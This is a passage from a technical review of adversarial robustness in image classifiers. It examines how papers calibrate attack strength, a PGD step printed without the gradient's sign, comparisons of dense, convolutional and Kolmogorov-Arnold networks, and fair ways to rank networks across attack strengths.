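The flat spectrum is the worst case in the theory, and it did harm the dense network. The second row fits the theory less neatly, because the penalty moved the spectra of the earlier layers only part of the way towards 1/n. Gerum and colleagues don't specify which layers of their deeper networks they penalised, so it is hard to match their results to a row of this table.

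Nassar and colleagues also tried Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It made networks more robust to attack than the spectral penalty did, although the CNN with the spectral penalty did better on images with random noise. The Jacobian-regularised networks' spectra did not follow 1/n. One reviewer concluded that a 1/n spectrum seems neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. Another noted that these spectra fall much faster than 1/n, which fits Gerum and colleagues' preference for higher α.

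### What the calibration leaves open

Gerum and colleagues write that they chose ε to lower accuracy to "about 50% of the validation accuracy", which literally means half of clean accuracy. The phrase could also mean 50% accuracy on all images. Half of clean accuracy is about 47% for the shallow MNIST network, so both readings give nearly the same ε. On CIFAR-10 they could give very different attack strengths, as in the earlier example with 62% clean accuracy.

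The attack strengths are plausible, since they are close to the mean DeepFool distances that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for similar networks. But 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01 are round numbers, and both dense networks share one of them, so Gerum and colleagues probably picked the nearest value from a short list.

They don't state which network they calibrated on. Each ε applies to a whole row of graphs, with dozens of combinations of α, β and attack, and at most a few of those can be at half accuracy. The natural choice is the network without a penalty, since the more robust networks then fall between half and full clean accuracy, with plenty of room to differ. Had they calibrated on the most robust network, the weaker ones might be crowded near zero, as in the Deep Defense comparison. They also don't state whether they set ε using FGSM or PGD. PGD should do more damage at the same ε,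 so the two attacks can't both halve accuracy exactly.

The experiment probably used the same validation images for calibration and scoring, because the data came from the Keras library, which provides only one split into training and validation images. This has little effect on the choice of ε, because 10,000 images give a small sampling error and every network in a graph faces the same ε. Picking the best α from the same images is riskier, because the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance.

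Differences between training runs add more noise than the choice of images, as the two runs of Inkawhich's CNN showed. Gerum and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring values of α means little. A steady rise across many separately trained networks, as with the shallow network, is much better evidence. The broad peak for CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence that values of α above 1 are better than 1 than that any particular value is best.

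A reader can compare values of α and penalty strengths within one graph, because the architecture, images, attack and ε are all the same. A reader can also compare the FGSM and PGD graphs of one network, because they share an ε. But as with the tests by Brendel and colleagues, accuracies aren't comparable across networks attacked at different strengths.

The best α can't easily be traced to architecture either. On MNIST, high α suited the dense networks but gave the CNN no clear benefit, while on CIFAR-10 it suited the CNN. Without a dense network on CIFAR-10, the effect of convolutions on the best α there can't be separated from the effect of the photographs.

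The supplement of Gerum and colleagues has graphs for other attack strengths, and they report similar results for the shallow network at several values of ε, so the exact calibration is much less of a concern for that network. For the other networks, plotting each one's half-accuracy strength against its α would avoid having to pick a single ε.

### A PGD step without a sign

Both papers print the same PGD step, and it lacks the sign function of the standard attack:

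xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.01 · ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))

Both use 40 steps, so a pixel whose largest gradient during the attack is g can move at most 40 × 0.01 × g = 0.4g before any clipping. To reach the edge of the pixel's permitted range, g must be at least ε ÷ 0.4. If the attack used only the gradient's sign, every step would be 0.01, however small the gradient.

| Network | ε | Gradient needed without the sign | Steps needed with the sign |
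|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 0.05 | 0.125 | 5 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.25 | 10 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |

These are large gradients for a confident network. For example, suppose the true class of an MNIST image has a logit 4 higher than its only serious rival, giving it a probability of 98%, and all 784 pixels affect this lead equally. Suppose also that FGSM at ε = 0.05 is just strong enough to erase the lead.

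1. FGSM moves every pixel by 0.05 and lowers the lead by 4, so the lead must change by 4 ÷ (784 × 0.05) = 0.102 per unit of each pixel.
2. The gradient of the loss is that slope times the probability of the wrong class, 0.102 × 0.018 = 0.0018.
3. The first unsigned PGD step moves each pixel by 0.01 × 0.0018 = 0.000018.
4. The gradient grows slightly as the lead shrinks. After 40 steps each pixel has moved by about 0.0008, less than 2% of ε, and the lead is still 3.94.

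If only 100 pixels mattered, with proportionally steeper slopes, the lead would still be about 3.4. So 40 steps of PGD would fail on an image that one step of FGSM can break. Averaging the loss over a batch of images, as training code usually does, further divides each image's gradient by the batch size.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) found a less extreme version of the same effect in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked dense MNIST networks (two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units) with a single step, using either FGSM or the raw gradient scaled so that the most affected pixel moved by exactly ε. At the same ε, FGSM lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by 23.2 points and the scaled gradient lowered it by 5.5. Unlike a fixed rate of 0.01, their scaling guarantees that at least one pixel changes by the full ε.

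Both groups have put their code online, so a reader can settle the question by checking whether the PGD loop takes the sign of the gradient.

**If the code has the sign**, the omission is only a misprint. The MNIST attack is then close to the standard one, since Mądry and colleagues also used 40 signed steps of 0.01, although neither paper mentions a random start. On CIFAR-10 the step equals ε. Starting from the original image, the first step would be FGSM, and every later step would move a pixel by the full ε, so before clipping to the range from 0 to 1 a pixel could only be at −0.01, 0 or +0.01 from its original value. Smaller steps might find more errors. For the CNN on MNIST, the difference between the attacks would be real, and the strong penalty would protect it against PGD but not FGSM.

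If the code doesn't take the sign of the gradient, the PGD results partly measure how large each network's gradients are. Any penalty that shrinks the gradients would then raise accuracy under PGD without moving the boundary between classes. Accuracy under FGSM would not improve, because a uniformly smaller gradient has the same signs. Gerum and colleagues found this combination, improvement under PGD but not FGSM, for the CNN on MNIST, which also needs the largest gradient in the table. That result would no longer count as evidence of robustness. FGSM would still support the results for dense networks and for CIFAR-10, but it is a weaker attack than PGD should be.

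Some evidence suggests that Nassar and colleagues omitted the sign from their written description of the attack but used it in their experiments. Without the sign, raising ε beyond the distance that pixels move changes nothing, so the robustness curve goes flat. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the FGSM and PGD curves continued until accuracy reached zero, which an attack without the sign would be unlikely to achieve. The reviewer noted one exception, the curve for Jacobian regularisation, which stayed high. That curve most needs a second test, because Jacobian regularisation shrinks the gradient that an unsigned attack multiplies by 0.01.

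The reviewer also asked Nassar and colleagues to plot FGSM and PGD on the same axes, so readers could confirm that PGD lowers accuracy more at every ε. Gerum and colleagues can make this check without a new experiment. If PGD leaves the unpenalised dense network near half accuracy at ε = 0.05, the printed formula is very unlikely to be the one they ran.

Even with a correct PGD attack, the tanh units would be a concern, because saturated units can distort gradients. A high α means that most units follow a few shared directions, and training might achieve this by pushing units towards −1 or 1. Neither paper reports attacks with images from other networks or with gradient-free search, which would show whether this happened.

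### Later work on spectra and dimension

Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, tested the α = 1 penalty on CIFAR-10 with a dense network that had one hidden layer. Their PGD formula includes the sign of the gradient, and the attack takes ten steps of size ε/10. They compared five networks: an ordinary one, three with one penalty each (the spectral penalty, a penalty on large weights, or a Jacobian penalty on the hidden layer), and one whose hidden layer learned by a local rule modelled on biological synapses.

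The spectral penalty produced a good power law but did not improve robustness. The penalized network did about as badly as the ordinary one under FGSM and PGD, and worse under random noise. The code is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Nassar and colleagues, since the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *BioInspiredRobustness* lists their public code as a source for the penalty. The missing sign can't fully explain it either, because they also found a gain under FGSM. The remaining differences include the images and the activation function, a power of ReLU instead of a sigmoid.

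The locally trained network was the most robust of the five and also had a power-law spectrum, but it was the least accurate on clean images. Holzhausen and colleagues scored each network only on the images it had classified correctly. Like the half-of-clean point, this can make a weak network look more robust than it is, so the locally trained network's lead is probably smaller than it appears. The networks trained with penalties on the weights and on the Jacobian came second and third, and neither had a power-law spectrum.

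Ren, Du and colleagues (2025) provide support for high α in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They used dense networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units, as in Gerum and colleagues' deeper network, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They trained one layer at a time to keep images of the same class close together relative to images of different classes, rather than penalising the spectrum.

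Averaged over ten runs, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM than networks with ordinary training. Their spectra had two straight sections instead of one, and the second fell faster than in the ordinary networks. Activity became lower-dimensional from layer to layer. Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to this, but their training method changes much more than the spectrum, and they tested only FGSM and random noise. Saturated tanh units could again make the networks look more robust than they are. Ren and colleagues scored networks on the area under the robustness curve, so their comparison doesn't depend on a single ε. Their pixels range from −1 to 1, so their attack strengths are numerically twice the equivalent ones in Gerum and colleagues' experiment.

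Ismalej and colleagues measured hidden activity differently, comparing how far an attack moves an image's representation with the typical distance between two clean images. They trained 45 networks on images altered by three kinds of one-step attack at five strengths, and reported that the defences ranked in opposite orders by accuracy and by displacement. Networks trained on attacks that used the scaled raw gradient lost the least accuracy but had the largest displacement.

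However, that accuracy ranking tested each network on the attack used to train it, and the scaled gradient is by far the weaker attack. When every network faced FGSM at the highest strength, the two measures agreed:

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Scaled raw gradient | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

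The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from unequal attacks, as Ismalej and colleagues partly acknowledge, and only a little from anything that accuracy doesn't measure.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found that robustness goes with low dimension in larger networks, though they measured the dimension of sets of inputs, not of hidden activity. For each class, they considered the set of all possible inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. In a wide residual network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, this set had a dimension, measured by participation ratio, of about 3,060 out of a maximum of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 rose as the dimension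 of these sets fell.

Part of that correlation may come from the sampling method. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's output reached high confidence. A fragile network reaches high confidence after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions. A robust network needs larger, more structured changes. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily small changes alter the network's output, which is close to what accuracy under attack measures directly.

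## Dense and convolutional networks compared directly

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) attacked a dense network and two CNNs at the same set of strengths, which Gerum and colleagues did not do. The paper is mainly about whether robustness depends on the images and the task, but its results also allow a comparison of architectures.

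### Three architectures, twenty runs each

| | Dense | LeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One hidden layer of 7,500 units | Small CNN | Residual CNN with 50 layers |
| Parameters | 23 million | About 60,000 in common versions | About 23.5 million |
| Training epochs | 300 | 300 | 125 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Kunhardt and colleagues chose 7,500 units to give the dense network about as many parameters as ResNet-50. LeNet is several hundred times smaller than either. Comparing the dense network with ResNet-50 therefore roughly controls for size but not depth, and comparing it with LeNet controls for neither.

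They enlarged the MNIST images to 32×32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels, so each architecture had the same 3,072 inputs on both datasets. They then drew 20 sets of random initial weights per architecture and trained from each set twice, once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10. This prevents a lucky set of initial weights from favouring one dataset. Different architectures can't share initial weights because their weights don't correspond, so comparisons between architectures rely on averages over 20 runs.

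The only attack was FGSM, at ε = 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. None of the networks had adversarial training.

### One number for a whole robustness curve

To avoid depending on one ε, Kunhardt and colleagues scored each network by the normalised area under its robustness curve. If f(ε) is accuracy under attack and ε₁ is the largest strength tested, the score is

R = (area under f from 0 to ε₁) ÷ (f(0) × ε₁)

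Dividing by the clean accuracy f(0) removes the advantage of a network that is more accurate before the attack. Dividing by ε₁ makes R equal to 1 if accuracy never falls.

They estimated the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines. Here is the calculation for the first set of results from Inkawhich's MNIST CNN, whose accuracy fell from 98.7% to 16.5% over the same range of ε.

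1. Average the accuracies at the two ends of each interval of 0.05. This gives 97.5%, 93.45%, 84.25%, 66.85%, 44.15% and 24.5%.
2. Average those six numbers, which gives 68.45%.
3. Divide by the clean accuracy: R = 68.45 ÷ 98.7 = 0.69.

The second set of results for the same CNN gives R = 0.65.

R is closely related to the minimal adversarial distance d(x). An image with d(x) = 0.06 stays correctly classified over the first fifth of the range from 0 to 0.3, so it counts as 0.2 in the average. With a perfect attack, R is therefore the mean distance of the correctly classified images divided by ε₁, where any distance above ε₁ counts as ε₁. For the five images in the earlier linear example, the mean is (0.06 + 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.30) ÷ 5 = 0.176, and R is 0.59. The half-of-clean point is the median of these distances, 0.18.

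Dividing by clean accuracy can also give a useless network a perfect score. A network that gives every image the same label has the same accuracy at every ε, so its R is 1. Relatedly, Kunhardt and colleagues warn that scores aren't comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes, because chance accuracy differs.

### The dense network comes last

The table gives the mean R of the fully trained networks, with the standard deviation over 20 runs in brackets.

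| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.313 (0.001) | 0.034 (0.0003) |
| LeNet | 0.521 (0.011) | 0.097 (0.008) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 (0.040) | 0.139 (0.038) |

The dense network scored lowest on both datasets, by a margin many times the variation between runs. LeNet scored far higher with a tiny fraction of the parameters.

The order of the two CNNs is less secure. With 20 runs each, the gap on MNIST is more than five standard errors. But ResNet-50 varied so much between runs that if the experimenters had trained each network only once, LeNet would have come out ahead about one time in ten (assuming roughly normal variation). The order also depends on when training stops:

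| Epoch | Dense, MNIST | LeNet, MNIST | ResNet-50, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.281 | 0.499 | 0.375 |
| 50 | 0.294 | 0.544 | 0.405 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.487 |
| 125 | – | – | 0.572 |
| 150 | 0.312 | 0.550 | – |
| 300 | 0.313 | 0.521 | – |

In the paper's MNIST tables, LeNet was more robust than ResNet-50 at every epoch at which both were tested, and ResNet-50 passed it only through a jump in its last 25 epochs. This contradicts a figure caption in the paper that describes ResNet-50 as the more robust network at every stage of training.

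Every architecture scored higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. To separate the effect of the images from that of the task, Kunhardt and colleagues averaged each MNIST image with a CIFAR-10 image, pixel by pixel, and trained networks to name either the digit or the object.

| Network | Naming the digit | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| LeNet | 0.255 | 0.087 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.296 | 0.084 |

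The images have the same statistics in both columns, so the task itself affects the scores. The digit scores are about half those on plain MNIST, which Kunhardt and colleagues attribute to the more complex images. Part of the drop is probably because averaging halves the contrast of the digit, which makes the same ε twice as large relative to it. The dense network again scores lowest in both columns, while the two CNNs score almost the same on objects.

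### What FGSM alone leaves open

Kunhardt and colleagues give three reasons for using only FGSM: it fooled their networks in preliminary tests, it let them train and attack more networks, and they weren't proposing a defence. They acknowledge that this goes against the advice of Carlini and colleagues and leave PGD for later work.

The choice of attack matters especially when comparing architectures. FGSM becomes less effective as the loss curves more, and the loss of a network with one hidden layer may well curve less than that of one with 50. Some of the CNNs' lead could therefore come from FGSM being less effective against them.

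This is a serious problem for the CIFAR-10 column. Under the trapezoid rule, clean accuracy has 2% of the weight in R, the three attack strengths below 0.1 have 23%, and the five from 0.1 upwards have 75%. The usual strength for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031, so most of the weight is on attacks at least three times as strong as usual. At those strengths, an effective attack would leave an ordinary network with almost no correct answers.

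The dense network behaves as expected. It scores 0.034, while a network that misclassified every attacked image would still score 0.021 from its clean accuracy alone. The difference of 0.013 means that, on average, the dense network kept at most a third of its clean accuracy at ε = 0.0125 and less than 2% of it across attack strengths of 0.1 and above.

Kunhardt and colleagues note that some of the CNNs' CIFAR-10 accuracy curves rise again towards chance at large ε. Suppose a network has 80% clean accuracy and returns to 10% accuracy from ε = 0.1 upwards. Its accuracy at those ε values alone adds 0.75 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.094 to its score, nearly all of LeNet's 0.097. This rise is an artefact of FGSM, and it would disappear if an image counted as misclassified once a smaller ε had caused an error. The CIFAR-10 scores therefore can't establish that the CNNs are more robust.

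The MNIST ranking of the dense network below LeNet has better support, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the same order with DeepFool.

*Adversarial Robustness of Different Network Structures*, a student project by Pogrebitskiy and Wyant for a 2024 course at Northeastern University, shows how the ranking of networks by robustness can change with the attack. They trained five networks on clean MNIST images and attacked them all at ε = 0.2.

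| Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Rank | Under PGD | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 99.27% | 81.84% | 1 | 30.73% | 3 |
| VGG | 99.51% | 78.65% | 2 | 22.52% | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 99.40% | 78.23% | 3 | 36.59% | 2 |
| ResNet | 99.34% | 75.99% | 4 | 41.63% | 1 |
| Dense, one hidden layer | 98.84% | 52.51% | 5 | 18.97% | 5 |

ResNet ranks fourth under FGSM but first under PGD. Clean accuracy can't explain the change in rank, since the four CNNs are within 0.3 points of each other on clean images. The dense network ranks last under both attacks, but it trails LeNet by 29 points under FGSM and only 12 under PGD.

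Even the PGD ranking is provisional. Pogrebitskiy and Wyant also tried the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, and all five accuracies matched PGD's to four digits. Their PGD probably had no random start either. Their attack also seems weak, because the plain CNN that Schott and colleagues tested fell to 50% accuracy at less than half this ε. More steps and restarts might change the ranking again. Pogrebitskiy and Wyant also report no repeated training runs.

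### Input dimension and untrained networks

All the networks that Kunhardt and colleagues trained had the same number of inputs. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), the number of inputs determines how vulnerable a network is before training, almost regardless of whether it is dense or convolutional.

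Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start from the estimate behind FGSM, that the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all d inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had inferred that vulnerability grows in proportion to d, which would be true if the average absolute gradient stayed the same as d grew. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that this average shrinks, because a unit with more inputs normally starts with smaller weights. In ReLU networks, each initial weight is usually drawn at random with mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps the activity from growing or fading from layer to layer.

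The gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any unit on it is off. Since the weights are random with mean zero, the cross terms in the squared sum cancel on average, so the expected squared gradient is the number of paths times the average squared contribution of one path. Each step of a path contributes a factor of 2/k for the squared weight and a factor of 1/2 for the chance that the ReLU is on, which multiply to 1/k.

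The calculation below is for the dense MNIST network from the first section, which has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units.

1. The number of paths from one pixel to one score is 300 × 100 = 30,000.
2. Each path contributes 1/784 × 1/300 × 1/100 on average.
3. The product is 1/784, so the typical gradient is 1/28 per pixel.
4. Over 784 pixels the absolute gradients add up to about 784 ÷ 28 = 28, which is √784.

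The widths of the hidden layers cancel, and only the number of inputs remains. (The exact totals differ by a constant factor, which doesn't depend on the architecture.)

Each pixel has fewer paths to the output in a convolutional network than in a dense one, but the weights along them are larger, because a unit with a 3×3 filter on a greyscale image has only nine inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a random walk backwards through the network to prove that these two effects balance. The walk starts at a class score and at each unit moves to one of its k inputs with probability 1/k. The probability of ending at a given pixel is the sum, over all paths to that pixel, of the product of the 1/k terms, and this equals the expected squared gradient for that pixel. The walk always ends at some pixel, so these probabilities add up to 1 and average 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. Every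 pixel is equally likely in a dense network, and nearly so in a CNN except near the edges of the image.

FGSM should therefore raise an untrained network's loss in proportion to ε√d, whether the network is dense or convolutional. For CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072), √d is about 55, roughly twice its value for ordinary MNIST images.

The proof has limits that matter for the comparison above:

- It covers networks with ReLU units but not residual connections, so it doesn't apply to ResNet-50.
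- Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, breaks the pattern. Each layer of 2×2 average pooling halves the gradients. Max-pooling and filters that skip positions have no such effect in the experiments described below.
- It concerns gradients, which are only half of the linear estimate of d(x), the margin divided by the gradient. An untrained network has no useful margins, and training changes both quantities.

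If a dense network and a CNN with the same inputs start out equally vulnerable, any real difference between them must arise during training or from parts such as pooling. The number of inputs also cannot explain why Kunhardt and colleagues found higher scores on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, because they used the same number for both. They found that networks trained on the enlarged three-channel MNIST images were slightly less robust than those trained on the originals. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the architectures also differed.

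### Input dimension after training

To test whether the effect survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained CNNs with eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters at every size, and spread the filters out so that they covered the same part of the picture. They attacked with PGD at the very small ε of 0.0008.

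Clean accuracy was the same at every image size, but the summed gradients grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable. From the smallest to the largest images, d rises 64-fold, so √d rises eightfold.

This growth isn't inevitable. Copying a pixel four times adds no information, and a network could divide each original weight equally among the four copies. Its outputs and robustness would stay the same because the sum of absolute weights would not change. Ordinary training didn't produce such a solution, but PGD training came close. As PGD training got stronger, the dependence on d weakened and eventually disappeared, though by then clean accuracy had begun to fall. The PGD-trained networks had about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size.

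During training, the gradients on training images shrank and stopped depending on d, even without PGD. The gradients on test images grew and kept the √d pattern, so the networks seemed to return towards untrained behaviour away from the training data.

The equality between dense and convolutional networks is proven for random weights. These experiments did not test whether it holds after training, because all the trained networks were convolutional.

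Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the image between layers: average pooling, max-pooling and filters that skip positions. All three kinds had very similar accuracy, but the networks with average pooling were the most robust. The gain was smaller than the theory predicts, and their gradients grew about tenfold during training. Because the choice of pooling can change a CNN's robustness even when its filters stay the same, convolutional networks should not be ranked as a single group.

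### Matching clean accuracy, or varying size

Another way to deal with unequal clean accuracy is to train the networks to about the same accuracy, instead of dividing by clean accuracy afterwards. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 CNNs with one, two and three convolutional layers, stopping early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. Each convolutional layer had 50 5×5 filters. They measured the Euclidean norm of DeepFool's perturbation relative to that of the image.

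The two-layer network was clearly more robust than the one-layer network, and a third layer added little. Changing the number of filters in the one-layer network had almost no effect. If the same is true of per-pixel attacks, depth could explain part of the dense network's low score compared with ResNet-50, since Kunhardt and colleagues gave the dense network only one hidden layer.

However, early stopping may have helped the deeper networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that late in training, a network can become much more vulnerable while gaining only a little accuracy. A deeper network that reaches 35% error sooner and stops training there avoids some of this added vulnerability.

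Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, varied network size much more widely. He trained 26 small CNNs with roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 parameters on clean images, with five runs each, and attacked them with FGSM and 20-step PGD. The average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose with the number of parameters on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, more consistently under PGD than under FGSM, and then levelled off.

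Larger networks were also more accurate on clean images, so Borji divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. Larger networks still tended to be more robust after this adjustment, but the trend was weaker. Some large networks were less robust than smaller ones both with and without the adjustment.

Two weaknesses in the attacks could have exaggerated the trend. Borji's PGD moves each pixel by 2/255 per step, so a pixel can move at most 0.157 in 20 steps, and when ε is larger than that, the attack can't use the full perturbation allowed. Width can also make a network look more robust than it is, as Lee and Chandrakasan found. The networks in each family also differ in several ways, including the numbers of filters and dense units, so the trend can't be attributed to any one difference.

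### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Since 2024, researchers have compared both kinds of network with the newer Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), in which each connection carries a learned function of one variable instead of a single weight. The function is usually a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. Convolutional KANs use such functions in their filters. Supporters hoped that smooth functions would keep small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output.

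Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, matched KANs with ordinary networks by number of parameters. These are the dense networks, which they trained on MNIST and two similar datasets and attacked at ε = 32/255:

| Size | KAN: parameters | KAN: hidden layers | Ordinary: parameters | Ordinary: hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 508,160 | One, 64 units | 508,810 | One, 640 units |
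| Medium | 4.7 million | Two, 256 and 1,024 units | 5.0 million | Two, 1,024 and 4,096 units |
| Large | 35.7 million | Eleven, up to 1,024 units | 33.7 million | Eleven, up to 4,096 units |

Under attacks with many steps, the small and medium dense KANs were less robust than their ordinary counterparts, but the large KANs were markedly more robust. Testing only one size would have missed this dependence on size.

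Matching the parameter counts also makes the networks very different in width. The small KAN uses ten parameters for each connection, so it has only a tenth as many hidden units. Its lower robustness could come from the splines or from the narrow layer, and this design can't separate the two effects.

*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) summarises several smaller experiments. In one, Ostanin and colleagues (2024) found that on MNIST a KAN was slightly more accurate than a dense network on clean images but lost accuracy faster under both FGSM and PGD.

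Another study, by Djosic and colleagues (2024), compared a dense network with four kinds of KAN on MNIST and found a reversal like the one in the student project. The dense network was the most robust under FGSM but among the least robust under PGD, where the best two were KANs, one built from Chebyshev polynomials and the other from sines and cosines.

Gradient masking may be the reason. Meymani and Razavi-Far report that these two KANs also lost a lot of accuracy under random noise, whereas the dense network withstood noise best. Random noise should do less damage than PGD at the same size, so if the noise in that experiment was no larger than the attack, PGD was failing on the two KANs. Functions built from waves can change slope many times over a short distance, so an attack that follows the slope would move in the wrong direction.

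### A ranking that doesn't depend on the attack

In all these comparisons, a network may appear more robust only because the attack works badly on it. Proven bounds avoid this problem. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2020) reports results for a dense network with five hidden layers of 100 units and for several CNNs, all trained to make their robustness provable. The upper bounds on robust accuracy below come from an attack, and the lower bounds come from an incomplete verifier.

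The table compares the dense network with the smallest CNN, which has fewer parameters (89,606 against 119,910 on MNIST, and 125,318 against 348,710 on CIFAR-10). The last column shows the two limits divided by clean accuracy.

| Images | ε | Network | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Dense | 93.3% | 88.9–90.8% | 95.3–97.3% |
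| | | CNN | 97.8% | 95.5–96.2% | 97.6–98.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Dense | 80.2% | 62.6–73.4% | 78.1–91.5% |
| | | CNN | 96.9% | 89.1–93.6% | 92.0–96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | Dense | 45.1% | 33.1–37.0% | 73.4–82.0% |
| | | CNN | 56.1% | 42.4–46.2% | 75.6–82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Dense | 33.5% | 19.0–23.8% | 56.7–71.0% |
| | | CNN | 42.6% | 24.9–30.5% | 58.5–71.6% |

In all four comparisons, the CNN's lower limit is above the dense network's upper limit. The CNN is therefore more robust on these test images, and a stronger attack could not reverse this order. The CNN also has fewer parameters, so its lead isn't due to greater size.

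On MNIST, the CNN also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack. The two networks' ranges don't overlap, but they are less than half a point apart at both attack strengths. On CIFAR-10, the ranges overlap almost completely, so the CNN's advantage under attack could come entirely from its higher clean accuracy.

The CNN has only three hidden layers, so the networks differ in depth as well as type. The training method may also suit the CNN better. Training at ε = 0.3 reduced the dense network's clean accuracy on MNIST to 80.2%, from the roughly 98% that dense networks usually reach, while the CNN lost much less accuracy. The proven ranking therefore applies to the architectures when trained this way, and neither network has comparable bounds after ordinary training.

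## How to set up a fair comparison between architectures

A ranking of networks can depend on ε even when the rest of the test stays the same. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert compared five training methods on one small CNN for CIFAR-10, with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and a dense layer of 100 units. They attacked all five networks with PGD, and the table gives the error rates.

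| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| PGD images | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Certified | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| PGD images plus a penalty on small margins | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Penalty on small margins under two distance measures | 54% | 74% | 91% |

PGD training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255, though its one-point gap from the next worst means little without repeated training runs. It differs much more clearly from certified training, with an error 5 points lower at 1/255 and 19 points higher at 8/255. Both strengths are within the range that researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, so an experimenter who reported only one could make either method look better.

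### Crossing curves

Two robustness curves cross when one network has more images that are very easy to attack and also more that are very hard to attack. Testing a few more attack strengths doesn't rule out a crossing between the tested strengths. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of strengths with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first has lower error at every strength in one list and the second has lower error at every strength in the other.

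Their proof places data points on a line, and a small version needs only seven. Two points of class 0 are at −6.5 and two at −8.5. One point of class 1 is at 5.5 and two are at 7.5. Classifier P puts its boundary at −5 and classifier Q puts its boundary at 5, so both classify every point correctly. An attacker who can move each point by up to ε causes these errors:

| ε | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
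| Errors by P | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors by Q | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The better classifier changes at every step. Real curves are unlikely to alternate like this, but crossings are common among large networks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet (larger photographs) networks at ten attack strengths. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. With a limit on the change to each pixel, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two.

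Some of this movement is probably noise, because each network was tested on 1,000 images and accuracies bunch together when the attack is very weak or very strong. Only one pair of networks swapped places under the per-pixel limit at an ε above the usual one, so most of the per-pixel reordering seems to happen at smaller ε, where clean accuracy still has a large influence.

### A ranking without a chosen ε

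Scionis and colleagues propose an index that uses the whole curve. They estimate the minimal adversarial distance d(x) of every image for every network, then take the largest distance that any network achieves on each image. The index is

(mean d(x) for the network) ÷ (mean over images of the largest d(x) for any network)

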